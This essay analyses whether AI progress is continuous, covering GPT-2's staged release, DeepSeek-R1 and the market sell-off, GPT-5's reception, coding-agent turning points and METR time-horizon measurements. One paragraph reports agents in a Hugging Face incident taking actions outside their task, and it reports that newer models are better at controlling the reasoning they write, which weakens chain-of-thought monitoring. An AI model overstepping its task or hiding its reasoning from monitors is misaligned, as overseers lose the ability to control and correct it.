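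Suppose that the harm from AI doubles every year and a new law takes two years to prepare. The harm will have quadrupled by the time the law takes effect, so a law that suits today's harm will be too weak by then, while one that suits the future harm will look four times too strict when it is proposed. People could easily use GPT-2 as an argument against writing laws for future harm. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's caution looks silly only in hindsight, because nobody knew in February 2019 what the model would do in public. A staged release let OpenAI find out while it could still hold back the larger versions.

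He also doubts that progress has been as smooth as OpenAI says. He lists GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, the reasoning model o1 and the research tool Deep Research as plausible discontinuities, because each seemed to open up new uses. This is weak evidence of jumps in capability, since it relies on how the models felt to use rather than on a measured trend. However, his argument about safety doesn't need such jumps. A safeguard can fail suddenly when a steadily improving model becomes capable enough to get round it.

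OpenAI could reply that iterative deployment is the best way to notice that a safeguard is weakening. This is true if the safeguard weakens gradually and the first failures are small enough to recover from. Mowshowitz accepts the policy if developers also use it to work out when to stop. He would allow much bolder experiments with models that a company can withdraw than with models whose weights it has published, because nobody can recall a published copy.

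### Who gains from the continuous view

A belief that deployment aids safety is convenient for a company that sells access to its models. Mowshowitz objected to OpenAI's comparison of ChatGPT with a Rorschach test for a related reason. He thought the launch mattered mainly as a "starting gun" for spending on AI and as a source of money and attention for OpenAI, which it helped turn into a product company. None of these effects depends on whether AI progress is continuous, so someone who expects smooth progress could still think that ChatGPT made companies race.

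OpenAI's commercial interest is a good reason to ask for evidence that the company would delay a profitable release if its tests went badly, though it doesn't make OpenAI's argument wrong. The withholding of GPT-2 is limited evidence of this, because OpenAI had no large business to protect in 2019. People who warn of sudden danger can also have something to sell, as critics pointed out when they called the withholding a publicity stunt.

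### "An Alien Mind"

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, returned to these questions in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), which still takes a recognisably continuous view of progress. He attributes progress in AI mainly to growing computing power. New algorithms matter, but he sees them largely as discoveries made along the way. He writes that, over several years, AI keeps becoming more intelligent as researchers scale it to larger computers.

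Yet Pachocki also expects "further capability jumps of equal or larger magnitude" than those of the previous three years, and systems that increasingly drive their own development. Both descriptions can be true, because a steep trend looks like a series of jumps to anyone who sees only the major releases. Pachocki gives no measurements that would show whether the jumps lie above the trend. He also says that large training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people who run them, which is harder to reconcile with a series of systems in which each prepares its makers for the next.

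Pachocki departs further from OpenAI's 2025 statement, which associated outsized caution with a belief in discontinuous progress. He wants "extreme caution" because progress may well continue along its present path. He argues that AI can become very dangerous without matching people at everything, as long as it surpasses them at enough things. As it overtakes people in more areas, it also becomes harder to tell how capable it is.

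Pachocki's main technical worry is whether lessons from one system will carry over to the next, as OpenAI's argument assumes. This requires a model's good behaviour in familiar situations to extend to new ones, and he says researchers have no satisfactory theory of when it will. He mentions an incident involving the company Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents kept to a rule against manipulating people but took other actions outside their task. Researchers can partly make up for the missing theory by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. But OpenAI's tests show that this is becoming less reliable. Newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning and are better at controlling what they write.

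These problems weaken the case for learning from each release, but Pachocki doesn't abandon it. He notes that advances in safety have often accompanied advances in capability. Human feedback helped create the first AI assistants, and reasoning models made it possible to monitor a chain of thought. He also thinks people will need powerful, well-behaved AI to defend computer systems against other AI, and he considers this the best argument for continuing to train smarter models quickly.

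But Pachocki thinks confidence in safety should determine how fast developers scale. He wants widely mandated safety standards, enforced by outside auditors, governments or international bodies, and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until such standards exist. He writes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". This answers part of Mowshowitz's objection, since Pachocki is asking developers to slow down before the worst harm has appeared. In doing so, he also concedes MIRI's point that progress can be predictable and still too fast.

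Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, his response to Pachocki, called the essay an excellent warning and titled his last section "Actions Speak Louder". Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, used the headline to contrast OpenAI's use of AI to speed up its research with its chief scientist's hope that the industry would slow down. Pachocki acknowledges this tension. He writes that OpenAI is directing its research towards AI that can improve itself because he believes that is the only way to stay at the frontier, but that he doesn't think speeding up the field is the right choice for researchers as a whole.

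## DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 in 2025

DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 were both fairly close to the trends of the time, but the public judged them in opposite ways. In January 2025, investors and commentators treated DeepSeek-R1, from a little-known Chinese laboratory, as a shock to the whole AI industry. In March, OpenAI published its argument for continuous progress. In August, many took the company's own GPT-5 as a sign that progress had stalled.

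### The week before the sell-off

DeepSeek is an offshoot of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer. In December 2024 it released V3, a general language model. The company said V3 matched American models and used chips more cheaply. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that V3 drew more attention to DeepSeek within the AI industry. According to S&P Global, the wider response was delayed, and investors became more aware of V3's efficiency only after R1 came out and DeepSeek's phone app became popular.

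R1 followed on 20 January 2025. DeepSeek made it by training V3 further to reason through a problem in writing before answering, as OpenAI's o1 already did. R1 roughly matched o1 on tests, and DeepSeek published R1's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone could run a copy. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens (word fragments) of R1's output, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1's.

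For a week, share prices hardly moved. *DeepSeek Flew Under the Radar*, a day-by-day account in the newsletter Surface Area, records that on 22 January the Bloomberg podcaster Joe Weisenthal asked whether such a cheap model should change how people valued AI companies and their suppliers. By then, people on social media had discussed who built R1, how they built it, and how much it cost.

In the sell-off on Monday 27 January, Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, lost 17 per cent of its market value, or $589 billion, which Insurance Journal (2026) calls a record for one day. By then DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's American app store. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026), a study of that social network, uses app rankings, share prices and press coverage to date the peak of public attention to that Monday. R1 was the same model as a week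 earlier, so a change in its abilities can't explain the delay.

### "AI's Sputnik moment"

The day before the crash, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’* (Hetzner, 2025) repeated the comparison and added that China might be about to overtake the United States. Kai-Fu Lee had used the same comparison for the Chinese reaction to AlphaGo.

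Andreessen was not the first to apply the phrase "Sputnik moment" to DeepSeek. *The real DeepSeek revelation* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, had done so more than two weeks before the crash, when R1 wasn't out yet. Lehane wanted the United States to attract more investment in AI, which would help OpenAI. Investors who heard the phrase in late January sold their shares instead.

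Albergotti called the panic a "mass hallucination" and wrote that specialists had been watching DeepSeek for most of a year and took large gains in efficiency for granted. In the *Observer*, the columnist Kenan Malik also rejected the comparison to Sputnik, which he thought revealed more about American anxieties than about DeepSeek (*DeepSeek and the Not-So-Sputnik Moment*, 2025).

### Amodei's cost curve

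The most detailed case that DeepSeek's work was gradual progress came from a competitor, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, he argued that V3 was an expected point on a curve of falling costs.

Amodei began with the general finding that more computing power in training produces better models. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same result with less. If an idea doubles efficiency, they can spend $5 million to reach a level that used to cost $10 million. In 2020, his team had estimated that better algorithms alone cut the computing needed by a factor of 1.68 a year. He guessed that the factor had risen to about four by 2025, including gains from hardware and other sources. Companies usually spend the savings on better models, so falling costs need not reduce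 their demand for chips.

Amodei then compared V3 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had trained nine to twelve months earlier for "a few $10M's". At the usual rate, an equally good model should by then cost a third or a quarter as much. But he considered V3 weaker, by the equivalent of at least a factor of two in computing power. His estimate amounts to this:

expected saving = 4^t × q

Here t is the number of years between the two models and q adjusts for the difference in quality. With t = 1 and q = 2, the expected cost falls by a factor of eight. Amodei concluded that it would be "totally normal" for V3 to cost an eighth as much as American models developed a year before, and that DeepSeek's reported cost of about $6 million was at best in line with the trend.

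He thought V3 was the real innovation and R1 much less interesting. Training a model to reason was a new technique, and even small sums spent on it brought large gains, so several companies could do it if they had a good model to start from. He suspected that R1 attracted so much attention partly because it showed users its reasoning, which OpenAI hid. But he thought it important that, for the first time, the company that first demonstrated the expected fall in costs was Chinese.

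Amodei had an interest in this conclusion because Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and because he was defending American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which R1 seemed to have made pointless. He also withheld the exact cost of Sonnet, so nobody else can complete his calculation.

DeepSeek trained V3 in November and December, which by Amodei's dates was seven to ten months after Sonnet, less than the full year in his eightfold figure. For that gap, the formula predicts that V3 would be 4.5 to 6.3 times cheaper. If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 was about 5.4 times cheaper, which is on trend. Even if Sonnet cost $50 million, V3 was just as good and only seven months separated them, V3 would have been about one year of progress ahead, far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a substantial jump.

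The yearly factor of four is a guess, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two similar estimates: a threefold gain each year, and a halving of the computing needed every eight months, which comes from the research group Epoch AI. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests a far higher rate for matching a level that other models have already reached. By that standard, V3 would have been behind the trend.

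### Checking DeepSeek's figures

Some sceptics suspected that DeepSeek had lied about its costs. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* checked them against the design of the model. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and it learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. A standard approximation gives the amount of arithmetic required:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

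DeepSeek reported using about 2.66 million hours of chip time to train V3, which would cost $5.3 million at $2 an hour. Epoch AI thought this was, if anything, a lot for a model of this kind, and estimated that the further training that turned V3 into R1 cost about $1 million. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) reports that a later peer-reviewed account put the main part of that further training at only $294,000, though other analyses have raised doubts about DeepSeek's figures.

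These figures exclude salaries and experiments. Amodei cited unconfirmed reports that DeepSeek owned 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, worth about $1 billion. Much of the alarm came from comparing the cost of one training run with the entire budgets of American companies.

Comparisons between single training runs still vary widely. Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, quotes estimated training costs of $79 million for GPT-4 and $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4 and cost about a fourteenth as much; a fourfold yearly gain would predict about an eleventh. But Llama came out only five months before V3 and cost 30 times as much. If the two were equally good, V3 was about two years ahead of the trend. Amodei's conclusion therefore depends partly on his choice of Sonnet, a much more efficient model than Llama. SemiAnalysis agreed with him in *DeepSeek Debates*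 that lower costs were no surprise, noting that GPT-4o, the model people compared with V3, dated from May 2024.

Epoch AI's account of DeepSeek's methods also supports the view that progress was gradual. DeepSeek had developed most of R1's ingredients during 2024, including a memory-saving method introduced in May with an earlier model, V2. Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek was about six months behind the leading American laboratories in efficiency, and attributed most of the price gap between R1 and o1 to OpenAI's large profit margin. The sudden fall in the price of a reasoning model is therefore poor evidence of an equally sudden advance in how to build one.

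### After the crash

A year later, Nvidia's shares were 58 per cent above their level after the sell-off. Insurance Journal described the idea that AI had become much cheaper and easier to develop as "largely a mirage so far". Demis Hassabis, whose company competes with DeepSeek, spoke of a "massive overreaction". Tufts University's *What We've Learned from the DeepSeek AI Shock, a Year Later* argues that investors had good reason to see through the hype at the time.

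Taboga reports that Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in early 2025 to $82 billion a year later. He also uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives programmers access to many companies' models. Closed models from four leading American laboratories handled 64 per cent of its traffic in the week of R1's release. Their share was 62 per cent a year later and 23 per cent by July 2026, although their total use had grown almost fortyfold. Because most of the shift to other models came in the second year, R1 is unlikely to have caused it alone.

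The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and the S&P 500 share index fell by 1.5 per cent, the same fall as in January 2025. But Nvidia lost only 4.6 per cent this time, while the Chinese laboratory Zhipu AI lost 35 per cent. K3 was close to the best American models in ability and price. Taboga suggests that investors read R1 as news about the demand for chips and K3 as news about competition. He warns that other events, including a renewed escalation of the war between the United States and Iran, also affected share prices. DeepSeek's next major model excited analysts less. The consulting firm Gartner titled its assessment *DeepSeek V4 Is Iterative, Not Disruptive* (2026).

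### GPT-5 and the "wall"

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Five months after making its case for gradual progress, the company described the model as "a significant leap in intelligence over all our previous models" in *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025). Sam Altman told reporters that GPT-3 had been like talking to a high school student, GPT-4 like a college student, and GPT-5 like "a PhD-level expert", according to the BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'*. He added that it was not AGI, according to Semafor's *OpenAI debuts GPT-5, calling it major upgrade from previous models*.

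*New Scientist* reported that GPT-5's modest gains suggested a slowdown, and the *Financial Times* asked whether AI was "hitting a wall". The critic Gary Marcus called the model "overdue, overhyped, and underwhelming".

Cal Newport made the most substantial argument for a plateau in a *New Yorker* article. He summarised it in a blog post, *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, which said that GPT-3 and GPT-4 had improved because OpenAI trained larger models on more text. After GPT-4, he argued, this approach produced smaller and smaller improvements, and companies turned to refining finished models for particular kinds of task. Newport compared this to tuning a car after the factory has stopped producing faster ones. He expected the new approach to bring better products, but no more large leaps in general ability.

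Many users complained that OpenAI withdrew its older models on the day GPT-5 arrived, and more than 4,000 people signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o, whose manner they preferred. GPT-5 also automatically sent each question to either a quick model or a slower one that reasoned first, and users often could not tell which had answered. *GPT-5 and the arc of progress*, an article in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, mentions mislabelled charts and faulty demonstrations at the launch.

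OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days and invited ten journalists to dinner. "I think we definitely screwed some things up in the rollout," Altman told them, according to Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*. *Sam Altman admits OpenAI 'totally screwed up' its GPT-5 launch* (Roytburg, 2025) reported the same admission in stronger words. Altman also said that revenue from programmers using OpenAI's models had roughly doubled within 48 hours. His reply was about the product and largely did not address Newport's argument, since programmers may have rushed to try GPT-5 because it was new and cheap, whether or not it was a leap.

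The *Financial Times* article also illustrates Robert Entman's point that frames work by omission. It quoted Miles Brundage as saying it made sense for people to focus more on AI's applications than on abstract ideas like AGI. *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, from the newsletter Obsolete, reports that the newspaper had cut the rest of his statement, which said that the technology was still advancing very rapidly. The newspaper updated the article after he complained.

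### Was the second jump smaller?

Alex Wilkins, who wrote the *New Scientist* article, told Obsolete that two tests supported his view, MMLU for general knowledge and HumanEval for programming. The table adds time horizon estimates from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the time a human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Obsolete gives all the figures.

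| Measure | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months since the previous model | – | 34 | 29 |
| MMLU | 44% | 86% | A few points higher |
| HumanEval | 0% | 67% | 93.4% |
| METR time horizon | 9 seconds | 5 minutes | 2 hours 17 minutes |

The second gain is smaller on both of Wilkins's tests, but this was almost inevitable. GPT-4 had scored 86 per cent on MMLU, so no later model could improve on it by more than 14 points. Counting errors instead of right answers gives a more even result. On HumanEval, GPT-4 made a third as many errors as GPT-3, and GPT-5 made a fifth as many as GPT-4, so the second reduction was proportionally larger. On MMLU, the first reduction was still larger.

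Epoch AI tried to avoid the ceiling by choosing different tests for each period that researchers cited widely at the time and that the older model did poorly on. It found large gains from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5. This method captures what people noticed, but it favours a large gain in both periods because it excludes any test that the older model already scored near the maximum on.

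Epoch AI acknowledges that there is "no single, objective measure" of long-term improvement and that its choice of tests was partly subjective. It measures gains in raw percentage points, although going from 90 to 95 per cent may be harder than going from 50 to 55. For some tests it had to use later versions of GPT-4, which probably makes GPT-5's gain look smaller.

METR's time horizon, unlike a percentage score, has no upper limit. By Epoch AI's figures, which differ slightly from Obsolete's, it grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Obsolete took this as a sign of a relative slowdown, while noting that the second interval was shorter. The slowdown disappears when the growth is adjusted for time. The first increase amounts to 5.2 doublings in 34 months, or one every 6.6 months, and the second to 4.6 doublings in 29 months, or one every 6.2 months. The second rate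 is about 1.05 times the first, too small a difference to show that progress had either slowed or sped up. Epoch AI considers both gains consistent with the longer trend.

Performance on tests may still exaggerate how useful a model is. Marcus told Newport that he did not hear many companies say the 2025 models were much more useful to them than the 2024 models. METR itself found in one experiment that AI tools could slow programmers down while making them think they were working faster. In another, it found that code that passed automatic tests often needed a lot more work.

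The jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 probably also made more practical difference than the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5. GPT-3 could barely follow instructions, while GPT-4 was good enough for companies to build into their products. Once a model is generally useful, its successor can't cross that threshold again, however much its scores improve.

### Thirty-four months and seven weeks

The timing of releases explains much of why the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 felt smaller than the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Between GPT-3 in May 2020 and GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI released little that the general public used until ChatGPT came out, near the end of that period. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, it released GPT-4o, o1, o3 and several others, and its competitors released many more. People therefore compared GPT-5 with models only a few months old, whereas they had compared GPT-4 with much older technology.

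The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score, shows how crowded the field became. GPT-4 held first place for about a year, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus took it, and the median leader has kept it for about seven weeks. The Decoder describes the recent jumps as faster but smaller.

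How often people change models could affect how sudden progress seems to them. If METR's time horizon had risen evenly from GPT-4 to GPT-5, somebody who changed to a new model every seven weeks would have reached GPT-5 through 18 improvements of about 20 per cent each, while somebody who went straight from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would have seen one 25-fold improvement.

The Decoder also calls GPT-4 an outlier at its launch, so spacing alone doesn't explain its long lead. But the time a model spends in first place is a poor measure of the speed of progress, because leads get shorter when more companies compete, even if the best score rises no faster.

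A whole number in a model's name suggests a new generation, but the company decides when to use one. In December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model that raised the best scores on some of the hardest mathematics, science and programming tests by more than ten percentage points. Obsolete argues that OpenAI could have called o3 GPT-5, and that it would have deserved the name more than the model that received it. Specialists had been using o3 for months when GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so the new model was only a small improvement for them. Interconnects called GPT-5 a solid step on the trend line and "nothing like a step change", but expected nearly all ordinary ChatGPT users to be happy with it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #61* also found no step change over recent models, but listed large advances over GPT-4.

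Obsolete saw this as a risk to OpenAI's policy of iterative deployment, because small steps may teach people to ignore each new model instead of preparing for the next. The AI safety advocate Dave Kasten said that within days of the launch, people in Washington were already discussing what would follow from GPT-5's "failure", though he did not think it was a failure.

### A year after the "wall"

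New models kept arriving quickly in 2026. By July, according to Taboga, OpenAI had reached GPT-5.6 Sol, while Anthropic was selling Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. By mid-September OpenAI had also released GPT-6 Astra, about 13 months after GPT-5. The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had been 29 months.

GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the ECI, the highest of any model at the time, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. The plateau that Newport thought possible did not appear within that year. Epoch AI also found that GPT-6 Astra led on mathematics but not on software engineering. This fits Newport's observation that the newer training methods improve some skills more than others, but it isn't evidence that overall progress would level off.

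Obsolete had made a different prediction in August 2025. It said that because competitors were releasing better models almost every month, no company was likely to repeat the effect of GPT-4 unless somebody built AI that could automate AI research. It added that a company that did this would have good reason to keep it secret.

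## Coding agents and the turning points their users named, 2025–2026

After GPT-5's release, journalists asked whether AI progress was stalling. Three months later, programmers using coding agents began to report that AI was still improving in their own work. Coding agents are programs that let a language model read and edit files, run commands and test the results. Experienced users mostly dated the change afterwards, and no match against a human player or solution to a famous problem had drawn attention to it.

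In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison dates the first to November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had been out for nine months, but Willison had not used it daily because he had to correct it too often. With Opus 4.5, its first attempt was generally right. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 models, released the same month, improved its agent, Codex, in much the same way. Many programmers experimented with the agents over the December holidays and were ready to use them for real work by January.

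The second turning point came in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5, a version of Anthropic's Mythos model that refused security work. Users had it for three days before the American government put it under export controls, and they got it back on 1 July. Willison uses "Fable class" for models that can solve a problem by brute force when given only a goal and the right tools. When he asked Fable 5 to help fix a display fault in a web browser, it devised its own way to take screenshots and built a small server to log what was happening. In November he gave two later models access to five microphones in a room full of boxes, and they located the source of an unexplained beep to within about 40 centimetres.

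Willison counts a third turning point in September and October, when models became good at three-dimensional modelling and game design. In August, Fable 5 had built him a game that played badly, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra had made one that was dull after 90 seconds. He cited these failures in a September talk to reassure people that they still had a role. Then he told Claude Opus 5.5 to make a boring strategy game "a LOT more fun". It spent 12 hours testing and rebalancing the game, and he found the result deeply entertaining.

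Willison has not decided whether Claude Fable 5.2 is a fourth inflection point or just an incremental improvement. He cites eight releases of his software tools in three weeks as evidence for an inflection point. He judges all these models by what they did for him, without a score. Neither the first inflection point nor the third corresponds to a single release.

### How a small improvement can change a habit

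On 4 January 2026, Willison described the first change as models getting "incrementally better in a way that tips across an invisible capability line".

Suppose a programmer can do a job by hand in 60 minutes. Giving it to an agent takes 30 minutes, for writing instructions and checking the result. If the agent fails, the programmer loses another 100 minutes: 40 to find the fault and undo the changes, and 60 to do the job by hand after all. If the agent succeeds with probability p:

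average minutes saved per job = 60 − 30 − 100 × (1 − p)

| Agent's success rate | Average time with the agent | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80 minutes | −20 minutes |
| 60% | 70 minutes | −10 minutes |
| 70% | 60 minutes | 0 |
| 80% | 50 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 90% | 40 minutes | 20 minutes |

Each gain of ten percentage points saves the same ten minutes, including the gain that takes the agent past 70 per cent. But at that level the programmer should switch from doing all such jobs by hand to giving them all to the agent.

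The break-even success rate depends on the user as well as the model. If automatic tests cut the 30 minutes to 15, the agent breaks even at 55 per cent. If a failure wastes 300 minutes, as it might in unfamiliar code, the agent has to succeed 90 per cent of the time. Programmers who do different kinds of work will therefore change their habits at different times, and better checking can make an agent worth using even without a better model.

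The example also fits METR's earlier finding that AI tools could slow programmers down. METR notes in its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that the models of the time could already complete about half of its hour-long test tasks.

### What Willison wrote on release day

Willison's first assessment of Opus 4.5 was much less certain. In *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, Willison (2025) describes a weekend with a preview version, which did most of the work on a large revision of one of his tools. When the preview expired on Sunday evening, he went back to the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 and "kept on working at the same pace". He called the new model excellent, but was not confident that he had seen a meaningful difference on his tasks.

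He named the inflection point six weeks later, which fits Abbott's argument that people can recognize a turning point only from what happens after it. In his January note he credited Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which came out in December, but in the later essay he named the GPT-5.1 models.

But a weekend was too short a test. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a 70 per cent success rate from an 80 per cent one takes about 300 jobs with each model. An agent's success rate could therefore pass the break-even level weeks before its user noticed. The release-day review also records that Opus 4.5 cost a third as much to use as the previous Opus, a change unrelated to reliability.

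### Other programmers that winter

LeadDev, a publication for software engineers, reported in January that many developers thought an inflection point had arrived. It quoted Gergely Orosz, who writes the Pragmatic Engineer newsletter, calling the November and December releases a "tipping point". *November Inflection* (2026), an entry on the software writer Martin Fowler's website, describes a programmer who stopped writing code by hand in late 2025, after almost four decades, without realising it at the time.

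These accounts are not fully independent. *November Inflection* quotes Willison's January sentence and also places GPT-5.2 in November. Willison has collected similar posts under a "november-2025-inflection" label, including one by Max Woolf, a sceptic who tried agents on increasingly ambitious projects. Programmers who noticed nothing that winter had little reason to post about it. Records of work are better evidence than recollections. Willison notes that the public coding activity of Tobias Lütke, Shopify's chief executive, rose markedly after November, though Lütke is only one person and a very unusual one.

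Some writers disagreed. The personal blog post *Anthropic releases Opus 4.5* saw "no more step change now" in text models, though its writer had not tried the new one. *Real AI inflection points alter system architecture* (O'Shei, 2026) answered Willison's essay with a stricter test. O'Shei argues that a real inflection point changes how engineers design systems or what those systems cost to run, for instance by letting engineers discard safeguards against a model's mistakes. O'Shei thinks such changes are rare because the surrounding tools and checks have to mature as well. By this standard, one programmer's trust in an agent does not mean that it has changed how a company builds software.

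### METR's time horizons

METR provides the best-known measurements for that winter. It pays skilled professionals to complete a set of mostly software tasks, records how long they take, and has each model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve of this kind:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's 50 per cent time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures task difficulty, and that agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

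In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave these estimates, in minutes, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets. (METR corrected an error in its calculations that March, so later figures differ.)

| Model | Released | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 122 (59–252) | – |
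| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 173 (81–411) | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

On the original tasks, the best models' horizons had doubled every 109 days since 2024. Opus 4.5 came out 109 days after GPT-5, so that trend predicts double GPT-5's horizon, or 276 minutes. Opus 4.5 measured 289 minutes, about a week ahead of the trend. The slower trend since 2019, which doubles every 196 days, predicts 203 minutes, putting Opus 4.5 a little over three months ahead. On the revised tasks, Opus 4.5 was almost exactly on the slower trend and well behind the faster one. METR also called GPT-5.1-Codex-Max an "on-trend improvement". These tests detected no departure from the trend by the November models.

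People who used only Anthropic's models had more reason to feel a jump, because the estimate more than doubled in the eight weeks between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. That comparison leaves out GPT-5, and the two models' confidence intervals overlap heavily.

The results are harder to reconcile with Willison's explanation, which depends on reliability. At an 80 per cent chance of success, the horizon was 26 minutes for GPT-5, about 30 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and only 27 for Opus 4.5. Together with the 50 per cent horizons, these figures imply that the chance of completing a one-hour task rose from about 67 per cent with GPT-5 to 71 per cent with Opus 4.5. In the imaginary example, that increase turns a loss of three minutes per job into a gain of one, which is enough to reverse the programmer's choice but not to make the agent "clearly faster", as Willison found it.

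METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas Willison was changing programs he had written himself and could quickly tell whether a result was right. An average success rate also doesn't show which tasks a model can do. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A programmer who learns which jobs an agent handles well can therefore get much more from it than its average suggests, and many people may have learned which jobs those were by experimenting over a holiday.

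The time-horizon scale may hide some improvement. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people two minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks taking 30, while difficulty rises steadily beyond that. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller step than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models that kept doubling their horizons after passing 30 minutes were probably improving faster than the chart suggests. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, but that individual models' horizons were much less certain.

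### A faster trend

METR's chart shows a bigger surprise in February 2026, which is not on Willison's list. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast in January that the best model would reach a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Her *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reports that METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which arrived only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks that long. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) said the result had turned the dial "from feverish to panicked". It also said that AI was getting twice as good every seven months, but a doubled horizon only means that the tasks are twice as long.

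When METR added an early version of Mythos in May, it warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. The chart therefore can't show whether Fable 5 was a jump. METR added much longer tasks in November, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports continued exponential growth on work that a computer can check. Models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

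Progress may have sped up even though no single model stood out. METR's November 2026 assessment, which Mowshowitz (2026) summarises in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, found that capabilities at Anthropic had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If the estimate is right, a steeper trend began in the winter of 2025, one that users could feel over several months but could not have seen in one release. The public can't fully check the estimate because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

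### Measuring models at work

An experiment with Fable 5 supports Willison's second inflection point. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to use either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The task had a clear goal and a measurable result, and Willison says such models excel at tasks of this kind, so the gain may be smaller on other tasks.

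Evidence from inside AI companies is less favourable. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from test scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times longer than OpenAI's real horizon and 41 times longer than Google's. Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, and Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard it sets for employees. Willison's enthusiasm for Fable 5.2 can still be justified, because a programmer who directs and checks a model needs less from it than an employer who wants it to replace an employee.

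### "AGI has arrived"

Company leaders made a much larger claim in September 2026, that AGI already existed. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the 3rd, and its president, Greg Brockman, called it a "generational leap". According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Brockman personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Three days after the release, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X, "AGI has arrived."

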